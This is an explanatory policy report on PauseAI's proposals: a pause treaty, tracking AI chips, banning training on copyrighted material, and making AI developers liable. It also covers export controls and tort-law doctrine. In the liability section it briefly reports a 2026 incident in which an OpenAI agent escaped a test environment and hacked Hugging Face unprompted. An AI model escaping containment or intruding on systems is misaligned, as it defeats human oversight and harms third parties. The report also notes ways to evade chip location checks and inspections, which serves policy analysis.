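# The national measures PauseAI wants before an international pause treaty

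## What PauseAI asks of governments and how the list has changed

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. He had come to fear AI after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he put his job as head of a software firm on hold. Only a handful of people came to the group's first protest, held that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Three years later, the group had branches in more than fifteen countries and had run on less than $600,000 in total, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Maxime Fournes is now chief executive,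 and Meindertsma sits on the board. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had already published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* instead describes a pause "of indeterminate length", which should end only when there is broad agreement that developers can proceed safely. The group also looked beyond national governments early on. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that demonstrators at PauseAI's London protests in July 2023 asked the UN Security Council for a global pause on the largest training runs.

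### The treaty

Developers train an AI model by using software to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output fits a huge body of data. For a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, this takes thousands of AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), weeks or months. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* uses the example of GPT-4, with 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone. One A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At a third of that speed, 25,000 of them would take about 46 days to perform 10^25 operations, which is one of PauseAI's thresholds.

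PauseAI sets out the treaty in a dated proposal on its website, which it revises. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wants all UN member states to sign up to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting a training run above a certain size (a billion parameters is the example) and again before releasing a model. The proposal would ban any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or looks likely to exceed GPT-4 in capability. The ban would lift only if someone could guarantee the system's safety. It would not cover narrow systems, such as software that reads scans for cancer. PauseAI accepts that the ban could last forever, since controlling such systems may be impossible.

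The capability condition is meant to catch smaller models that better methods have made dangerous. PauseAI admits that it is also the hardest condition to apply, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Tan pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers can also make a finished model perform better by giving it more computation for each answer, which a limit on training does not restrict.

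### The demands on single countries

Before turning to the treaty, PauseAI says individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", meaning a pause. It addresses this "especially" to "the US (or California, specifically)", because virtually all the leading AI companies are there. PauseAI adds that 64% to 69% of the US public support a pause.

Below the treaty proposal, the page lists two measures under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down". The first is a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material, which PauseAI says "helps with copyright issues, slows growing inequality and slows down progress towards superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). The second is to hold developers "liable for criminal acts committed using their AI systems", which PauseAI says "gives model creators more incentives to make sure their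 models are safe".

PauseAI gives the copyright and liability proposals two sentences each, with no draft law and no estimate of how long either would delay AI development. Only the copyright entry includes delay among its reasons. The liability entry is about incentives, and the claim that liability would slow anyone down comes only from the heading above it. PauseAI does not say who should enact these measures or that they should come before the treaty. But copyright and liability are largely matters of domestic law, so a parliament could legislate on either without waiting for other countries, and it makes sense to treat them as interim steps.

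The October 2024 text lists "tracking GPUs" first among about ten ways to verify compliance with the treaty, alongside energy monitoring, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections of data centres. Other PauseAI pages come closer to treating the tracking of chip sales as a measure in its own right. *Implementing a Pause internationally*, an undated guide, recommends export controls on GPUs and adds that "keeping track of sales would be a good first step". *Building the Pause Button* lists jobs for governments, including mapping which companies and data centres now hold AI chips and setting up a body to license their use.

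PauseAI has also grown more confident about what tracking can do. An earlier version of its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* said that sales records would reveal "at least some underground AI development". The later version says tracking will detect "large-scale AI development", because big clusters also need special buildings and enormous amounts of power. The second claim is easier to defend because it leaves out the small secret projects that sales records are most likely to miss.

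### What changed between versions

In its revision of 4 February 2025, PauseAI rewrote the headline demand and the route to a treaty (PauseAI, 2025). The next revision in the table dates from 5 April 2026 and is known from five excerpts (PauseAI, 2026).

| | October 2024 | February 2025 | April 2026 (excerpts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to pause | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Training of "the most powerful general AI systems" | Not in the excerpts |
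| Capability line | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU | Not in the excerpts |
| Size lines | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | Unchanged | Not in the excerpts |
| Treaty | Summit; all UN members sign | New process that no single country can veto | Coalitions of countries can veto deployments |
| Chip tracking | A way to verify the treaty | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Copyright ban and liability | Both listed | Unchanged | Not in the excerpts |
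| Analogy for limits on publishing | Illegal pornography | Unchanged | Biosecurity |

The new capability line is a smaller change than it looks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, so PauseAI had in effect replaced the model's name with its score. That threshold was already out of date when PauseAI adopted it, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 88.7% in May 2024. Applied literally, the 2025 text would forbid training new systems that were no better than ones the public had been using for months.

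The treaty-making part changed more. By February 2025 governments had held three AI safety summits without agreeing on anything binding, and PauseAI concluded that ordinary treaty-making might take longer than the world has. It asked for a faster process that includes the US and China and that no single country can block, yet that also has "buy-in from all countries". It did not explain how to get both. The 2026 excerpts name the agency the AI Safety Agency and give a large enough coalition of opposing countries the power to veto the deployment even of a *safe* superhuman system, including the instructions and values its makers put into it. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the head of the British branch, supplies the reason: countries that fear exclusion from the benefits of AI would have something to bargain with. (*One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) is also the best record of what a national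 branch does from day to day.)

The slow-down list stayed the same, word for word, through the first two versions. It is unclear whether it survived the 2026 revision, because none of the excerpts comes from that part of the page. No copy from 2023 has turned up, so it is also unclear whether chip-sales tracking was ever a separate item in the proposal, though it was not one by October 2024.

### The long-term items

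The proposal ends with a section called "Long term policy". Unlike the copyright ban and liability, its two measures are meant for a future in which halting big training runs no longer works. Today's runs cost millions of dollars and need rooms full of chips, which an inspector can find. PauseAI expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and better ways of running finished models. It also wants them to consider limits on the hardware itself, from lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) to photonic and quantum computing. The restriction on ways of running models partly answers Tan's objection.

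On its page about failed pauses, PauseAI quotes AI researcher Nora Belrose's estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which means sixteen times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. On that trend alone, a $100 million training run would still cost about $6 million after a decade and $400,000 after two. For the cost to fall to a few thousand dollars within a generation, most of the drop would have to come from better algorithms. The publication limits therefore matter more than the hardware limits, but they are weaker. PauseAI itself says that hardware is easier to trace than software. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the broader worry that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

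PauseAI has changed how it argues that governments can restrict such knowledge. In 2024 and 2025 it wrote that they could ban algorithms by similar means to those they use against "illegal pornographic media", and *Building the Pause Button* makes the comparison explicit, noting that child pornography is illegal to make, distribute and possess. The 2026 excerpts use biosecurity as the comparison instead, and PauseAI writes that limits on publishing dangerous research have worked "quite effectively" there. The newer analogy is less jarring and implies a gentler policy, since biologists rely mainly on review boards and funding rules, and people are not imprisoned for possessing a paper. But the precedent is mixed. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind the next spring, and the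 journals published both papers in full.

In the US, a ban on publishing an algorithm would also immediately face a First Amendment challenge. willrinehart, a research fellow commenting on a series of essays about pausing AI, called them "legally naive" for leaving out the First Amendment and *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In that 1990s case, a mathematician challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code, and federal judges treated the code as protected speech. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text mentions this problem.

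### Should one country go first?

The proposal asks countries to pause "right now", but its next paragraph says that "we cannot expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage" by pausing for a long time while others continue. These statements are in tension, and most of PauseAI's other writing supports the second.

The objection to going first is that a country that pauses alone bears all the lost revenue and strategic weight but only slightly reduces a danger that everyone shares, because its rivals keep building. It gains by continuing to build if its rivals pause, and loses even more by pausing if they don't. Each country therefore carries on, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. PauseAI calls this "a classic prisoner's dilemma" and concludes that a national pause might be worse than no pause at all if it lets "potentially worse actors" reach human-level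 general AI first.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* concedes that "we should not expect a local pause" and offers two ways round the problem. The first is the treaty, which changes countries' incentives by punishing defectors. Elsewhere PauseAI says that economic sanctions may be enough but that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". The second is what it calls a unilateral supply-chain pause. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for AI training, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop.

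Restricting the supply chain is the more interesting answer because it would let a country act alone without falling behind. If the Dutch government halted ASML's exports, it would hold back every country at once. PauseAI overstates the effect, however. Chips already in data centres would keep running, so an embargo would only slow the growth of computing capacity. *Building the Pause Button* also reports that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, could already make AI chips without ASML's best machines, though about three years behind and with many defective units. A long embargo would give China a strong incentive to close that gap.

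The words "for a long time" leave room for a reading on which the call for a US pause still makes sense. A country in the lead can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken, and it might use those months to open talks and show that it is serious about them. This works only for a short pause, and PauseAI wants one with no end date. Under PauseAI's own terms, an American government that paused first would have to restart when rivals drew level, with the safety problem unsolved, or let them overtake it. The copyright ban and developer liability raise a milder form of the same difficulty, since they too would burden domestic developers more than foreign ones.

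By 2026 the leadership had settled the matter, at least in its messaging. Da Rui and Fournes list "West pauses, China wins" among the ways their movement could fail and answer that the demand is for a binding treaty, "never a unilateral pause". This seems inconsistent with the sentence about California. They also argue that the race with China is partly self-fulfilling, because American talk of winning pushes Beijing to compete, and that Chinese official documents have begun to list loss of control over AI as a risk. They acknowledge a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. A commenter under their post raised the more practical concern that PauseAI does not operate in the US or China, the two countries whose signatures matter most, and guessed, without data, that a treaty is three times more likely to succeed if started by American policymakers than by Australian ones.

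### What the national groups have lobbied for

Most of the campaigning in 2025 and 2026 was for the treaty or for general safety rules, and little of it drew on the slow-down list. For the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, branches in about a dozen countries asked people to write to their politicians. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the demands as independent safety tests before release, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between states. The same month, PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament to get the EU to open treaty negotiations. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November and, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), called on Germany to start work on an agreement with its EU partners and Britain. French volunteers spent part of the year on a campaign about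 jobs, as a way to introduce people to the larger subject.

PauseAI UK's year in Parliament included an open letter from more than 60 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, a debate in December 2025, and a proposed amendment that would have the UK AI Security Institute told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. In 2026 the group launched a campaign for an AI Liability Bill, which *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the most useful law Britain "could realistically pass in short term". PauseAI US, a separate group, worked with the law professor Gabriel Weil on a ballot initiative for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. It also says its supporters made 500 calls to their representatives against a federal move to override state AI laws, which matters to anyone who hopes California will act first.

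None of these campaigns includes the copyright ban. They mention chip tracking only as the reason a treaty would be enforceable. The British group generally leaves such details to organisations like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafts treaty texts.

Some legislators have moved towards national bans without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). It has not become law, and by November Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A cross-party Artificial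 Superintelligence Bill reached the House of Commons on 8 September, and PauseAI Deutschland complained in November that the Bundestag had nothing like it.

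## Tracking the sale of AI chips

PauseAI considers the AI chip supply chain "relatively easy to control" because Nvidia has a near-monopoly in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in lithography machines. Its guide to an international pause therefore starts with export controls and sales records. PauseAI wants the rules to tighten later, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

### The supply chain in 2026

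The claim about manufacturing has held up better than the claim about design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC still fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and no rival can match its scale or yield. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* adds narrower points of control, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors and lenses. It also notes that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded.

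*Building the Pause Button* lists several competitors to Nvidia, including AMD and Google. Google matters most for a register because it designs its own AI processors, has TSMC make them, and runs many of them in its own data centres. Those chips can go from the factory to a training run without anyone selling them. A register has to start at the factory because tracking sales alone would miss one of the world's largest AI developers.

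Chinese-made chips are a bigger gap. Huawei designs AI processors that SMIC makes in China, so a count at TSMC's factories would leave them out, and the Chinese government would have to register them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 5.5%) to China. The data cover chips with known owners, so they may leave out smuggled ones.

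### How a register would work

PauseAI does not explain how governments should track sales. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the general idea of following every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a known facility. In practice, the manufacturer would give each chip an identifier, preferably a cryptographic key inside the chip that nobody can relabel, and report how many chips it had made. The seller would report the first buyer. Each owner would record which data centre holds the chip and report any resale or scrapping. Inspectors would visit the data centres and compare the chips in the racks with the records.

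The factory count is the most useful entry because the other entries have to add up to it. If TSMC packages 100,000 chips and owners can account for only 96,000, the authorities know that 4,000 are missing, even if they don't know where they are. Inspectors can audit a sample instead of every chip. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

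Whether 4,000 missing chips matter depends on what somebody could do with them. Nvidia's H100, a common unit for measuring AI hardware, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Developers rarely get more than a fraction of that in practice, so assume 40%, and assume a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, PauseAI's threshold, the sum is:

chips needed = 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 3,200

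The missing chips would be enough. A developer could also use 1,600 chips for 180 days, so no single chip count separates harmless owners from dangerous ones.

A government with a complete register would know who could run a large training job, where, and how fast that capacity is growing. It would not know what the chips were being used for. A company with 100,000 registered chips could still train whatever it liked unless a second rule required a licence or capped the size of the run. PauseAI proposes such a rule, under which chip designers would have to install firmware that lets a chip work beyond a set number of cycles only with a licence, and a single authority would hold the keys.

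Information on chip sales is still worth collecting early because old sales are hard to reconstruct. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. A government that had kept such a registry for several years would have most of its own declaration ready when treaty talks began.

### Export controls and location checks

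The US once came close to having a domestic register of AI chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, US policy has focused on keeping chips from China.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions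 of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so around 750 of them reach the threshold. That many would need just over a year to complete the 10^25-FLOP run. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

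The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on to others. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction, which makes this part of the rule resemble a sales register. The government will therefore receive records of some American companies' chips in these countries, but not of their chips in the United States.

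The Chip Security Act would go further. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original House bill would have required companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location verification before exporting them. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. PauseAI says the method can be accurate to tens of kilometres, but warns that owners may be able to disable location tracking or fake the result.

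The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose any measure, and location signals are only one of about four options it could choose from. Rehman criticises another option, "periodic" inspection, because an owner who can predict a visit can move the evidence first. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the point is sound and applies equally to a domestic register.

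The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account, but its later conduct supports it. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software if they were customers outside the US. The software can track processors for government audits.

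The bill is close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a bill that would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another on chipmaking equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not voted on this one by 4 December.

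Even if the bill passes, PauseAI will not have the measure it wants. The March text covers chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". Most of the companies PauseAI worries about train their models on chips that never leave the country. Export controls are meant to detect chips that have reached the wrong country or customer, while a register for a pause has to show how many chips any one operator can bring together, whatever its nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the largest operators on that register.

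The two policies also have different aims. PauseAI wants to track chips so that nobody builds a superintelligence, while the US government wants to sell them to everyone except its rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips" and commits the US to promoting American technology around the world.

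Controls with that purpose can also loosen when relations improve. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and in December allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. A register that started and stopped like this would permanently lack records of some sales. However, the technology for verifying chips' locations could be reused. Once it works for chips in Malaysia, extending it to chips in Virginia would mostly require political will.

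### Smuggled, rented and already sold

Smuggling is the most common reason for doubting that governments can keep track of chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Feith (2026) had told the same committee in June that smuggling and legal loopholes may have let "vast quantities" of the most advanced US technology reach China. Smuggling is as much an argument for a register as against one, because nobody can say how many chips have gone without a full count. But a register would reveal losses only after they happened, and it would not recover the chips.

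Renting is harder to deal with because it is legal and ordinary. A start-up that owns no chips can rent 3,200 from a cloud company for three months, and a register would list only the cloud company. The November rule closes this gap for Chinese customers. To close it for everyone, cloud companies would have to identify and report their large customers, much as banks do. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a requirement.

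*Building the Pause Button* proposes tracking the chips already in use by listing every company and data centre that has AI chips and calling them. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out about 300 of the 90-day runs at once, although one owner is very unlikely to have them all. The untraced chips should matter less as they wear out, provided the register captures every new one.

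Owners also have reasons to object. PauseAI proposes tracking "GPUs", which include the graphics cards in millions of gaming computers. Registering them all would be intrusive and almost useless. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI processors, though they leave open whether consumer cards could also be used to break an agreement. Setting a minimum size for monitoring would exempt most people. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts monitoring at 16 H100s, which is far beyond a hobbyist's budget but well within a university department's. Companies would also worry about a government database showing where their most valuable equipment is, because a leak would help thieves and foreign armies. Letting only the regulator see the database would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

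### When the chips become too few to find

A minimum size only works if dangerous training runs stay above it, and algorithmic progress is the main reason to doubt that they will. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. If that continues, the 3,200 chips in the earlier example would fall to about 540 after one year and 90 after two. The table shows how the facility would change, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per H100 and their descriptions of cooling equipment.

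| Years from now | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Probably chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 1 | 540 | 0.5 MW | Fewer of the same chillers |
| 2 | 90 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 3 | 15 | 0.015 MW | Nothing (two servers) |

The sixfold rate may not hold for small runs, since some improvements could help only at large scale. But even at a threefold yearly rate, the run would need only about 120 chips after three years. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year just to require its location checks.

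Koopmanschap and Barten examine how few chips there can be before each kind of enforcement stops working. Monitoring chips in known facilities does not depend much on the number, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually and cut the power if necessary. Tracking new chips from the factory also works for small numbers, although 90 chips are easier to divert in transit than 3,200. Finding hidden chips is the first to fail as the number falls. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on so small a building. Detection is much less reliable below that size, and if the owner is actively hiding the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

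The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, PauseAI's threshold, needs only a third of that many chips, so an unregistered operator could already exceed the threshold in a building that satellites would probably miss. This is the best argument for starting a register soon, with or without a treaty, because nobody has to search later for chips that were recorded at the factory.

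Evidence from Anthropic suggests that chip counts are also a poor guide to what a developer can build. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On the assumptions above, 32,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that outsiders had typically overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. A register should therefore be a good way to identify the companies likely to advance the frontier, but a much worse way to identify developers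 who repeat their work a year or two later.

One way to improve a model after training, which Tan raises, is to give it more computation for each answer. This is a problem for limits on training but less so for a register, which counts chips whatever they are doing. Further training of an existing model is a bigger problem because it can take so few chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit additional training above 10^23 FLOP, but 32 H100s, which fit in four servers, could do that much in 90 days. Anyone with that hardware who can download a capable model could therefore break the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that restricting research might slow the fall in the number of chips required, but nobody has yet estimated by how much.

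## Holding developers liable for what their models are used to do

PauseAI asks governments to hold "AI model creators liable for criminal acts committed using their AI systems". Liability would give developers more to lose by releasing a dangerous model, while a chip register would help governments identify who could train one. PauseAI's wording could mean three different things.

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to pose as a pensioner's bank and persuades him to transfer $200,000. If "liable" means criminally guilty, a court would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the developer took part in the fraud. That usually requires proof that someone at the company knew about the fraud and meant to help, not just that the company sold a tool fraudsters use.

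Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 because the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University had talked to ChatGPT beforehand. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* explains that anyone who aids or counsels a crime in Florida counts as a principal. Uthmeier said that a person who had done what the bot did would face a murder charge, but he called the question of OpenAI's own guilt "uncharted territory". A post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes making whoever runs a model criminally liable for its actions, as companies sometimes are for their employees' actions. One commenter replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single act by an ordinary employee.

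The more natural reading is that the developer would owe the pensioner damages. A court would then have to find, on the balance of probabilities, that the fraud happened, that the criminal used this developer's model and that the model contributed to the loss, but nobody would need to catch the criminal first. This reading best fits PauseAI's stated reason, that liability gives developers an incentive to make models safe.

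The broadest reading does not require a crime. The pensioner could then also recover his money if an AI agent had sent it to the wrong account by mistake. PauseAI US's ballot initiative for strict liability covers such cases, but the wording of the proposal does not.

Read literally, PauseAI's sentence covers fraudsters and terrorists but might not cover an AI that escapes human control, which is what PauseAI fears most. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No user had asked it to. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, so it is doubtful that anyone committed a criminal act "using" the system.

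### Negligence, strict liability and causation

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, the pensioner would have to prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that the developer fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done, and that this caused his loss. He might argue that a competent company would have blocked requests to impersonate a bank, but most of the evidence for that is in the developer's own files.

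Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Such people must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were, because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous even with care. Weil thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

But the pensioner would still have to prove causation, which has two parts. The first is the factual question of whether the fraud would have happened anyway, perhaps with a rival's chatbot. The second is whether the developer's connection to the loss is close enough to count in law. A deliberate crime by someone else, which lawyers call a superseding cause when it has this effect, can break that connection. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to the US Senate that developers may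 escape liability for this reason, although they have the most control over who gets access to powerful systems.

A crime by a third party does not always break the chain of causation. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder, because locks are there to keep intruders out. A developer that has received a hundred reports of fraudsters posing as banks is in a similar position, whereas one facing an entirely new kind of scam has a better defence. A legislature that wanted to put PauseAI's proposal into law would therefore have to specify when a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility, even if it chose strict liability.

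### What a developer saves by being careful

Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, five times its cost. A developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would take the precaution even if no regulator required it.

Now suppose the company could pay only $100 billion before going bankrupt. The precaution saves it 1% of that, or $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion the precaution costs, so the company skips it. The precaution would make financial sense only if the company had at least $200 billion to lose. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. The problem gets worse as the possible disaster grows, so liability is weakest against the risks that led people to found PauseAI.

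Weil proposed compulsory insurance as one remedy in a February 2026 talk at Harvard. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer with $500 billion at stake would save $5 billion in expected claims if the developer took the precaution, so it could offer the developer a discount larger than the precaution's cost. But no insurer sells cover for $1 trillion or for human extinction.

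For the uninsurable part, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe. Suppose the same $2 billion precaution would also prevent a smaller accident that has a 10% chance of happening. The company's bankruptcy leaves $900 billion of the disaster unpaid, which at a 1% chance is an expected $9 billion. If a court imposed $90 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected loss from skipping the precaution would rise by 10% of $90 billion, or $9 billion. Together with the original $1 billion, this restores the full $10 billion incentive.

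American courts could not award such a sum today. If the accident caused $10 million of damage, the punitive award would be 9,000 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges another weakness, which is that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil would make the award depend on how closely the risk of such accidents is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, which a jury would find very hard to judge.

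An essay in Lawfare proposes making the whole industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot, similar to the funds American states use when insurers fail. If there were five companies worth $100 billion each, four of them would have $400 billion at risk from the fifth one's behaviour, and would gain $4 billion if it took a precaution. They would have good reason to pay for the precaution themselves or to refuse to work with a company that would not take it. The proposal depends on rivals watching one another, which they already do, and does not require anyone to foresee the accident.

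### The Future of Life Institute's bill

PauseAI has not drafted liability legislation, but the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, has. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states published in July 2026, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

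The pensioner's $200,000 is far below the threshold, but the bill adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths in a year could qualify. Five thousand frauds of the same size would total $1 billion, though a court might decide that stolen money is not "damage to property". PauseAI's wording sets no minimum and would apply to all 5,000.

The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, a number left in square brackets for legislators to change. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, instead applies the threshold to individual models. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less computation than that, so the summary's version would exempt them. The bill's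 text would cover all of a company's sufficiently dangerous models once the company had carried out a single run above the threshold. Neither version would cover a newcomer that reached the frontier with better algorithms and never made such a run.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. This closes the gap in PauseAI's wording, because the bill would cover a model that escaped and shut down a power grid. The bill would also cancel contracts that make other businesses pay a frontier developer's damages, and it would exempt those who host, resell or build on the models. If several developers made one model, each would be liable for the full damages and could then recover shares from the others.

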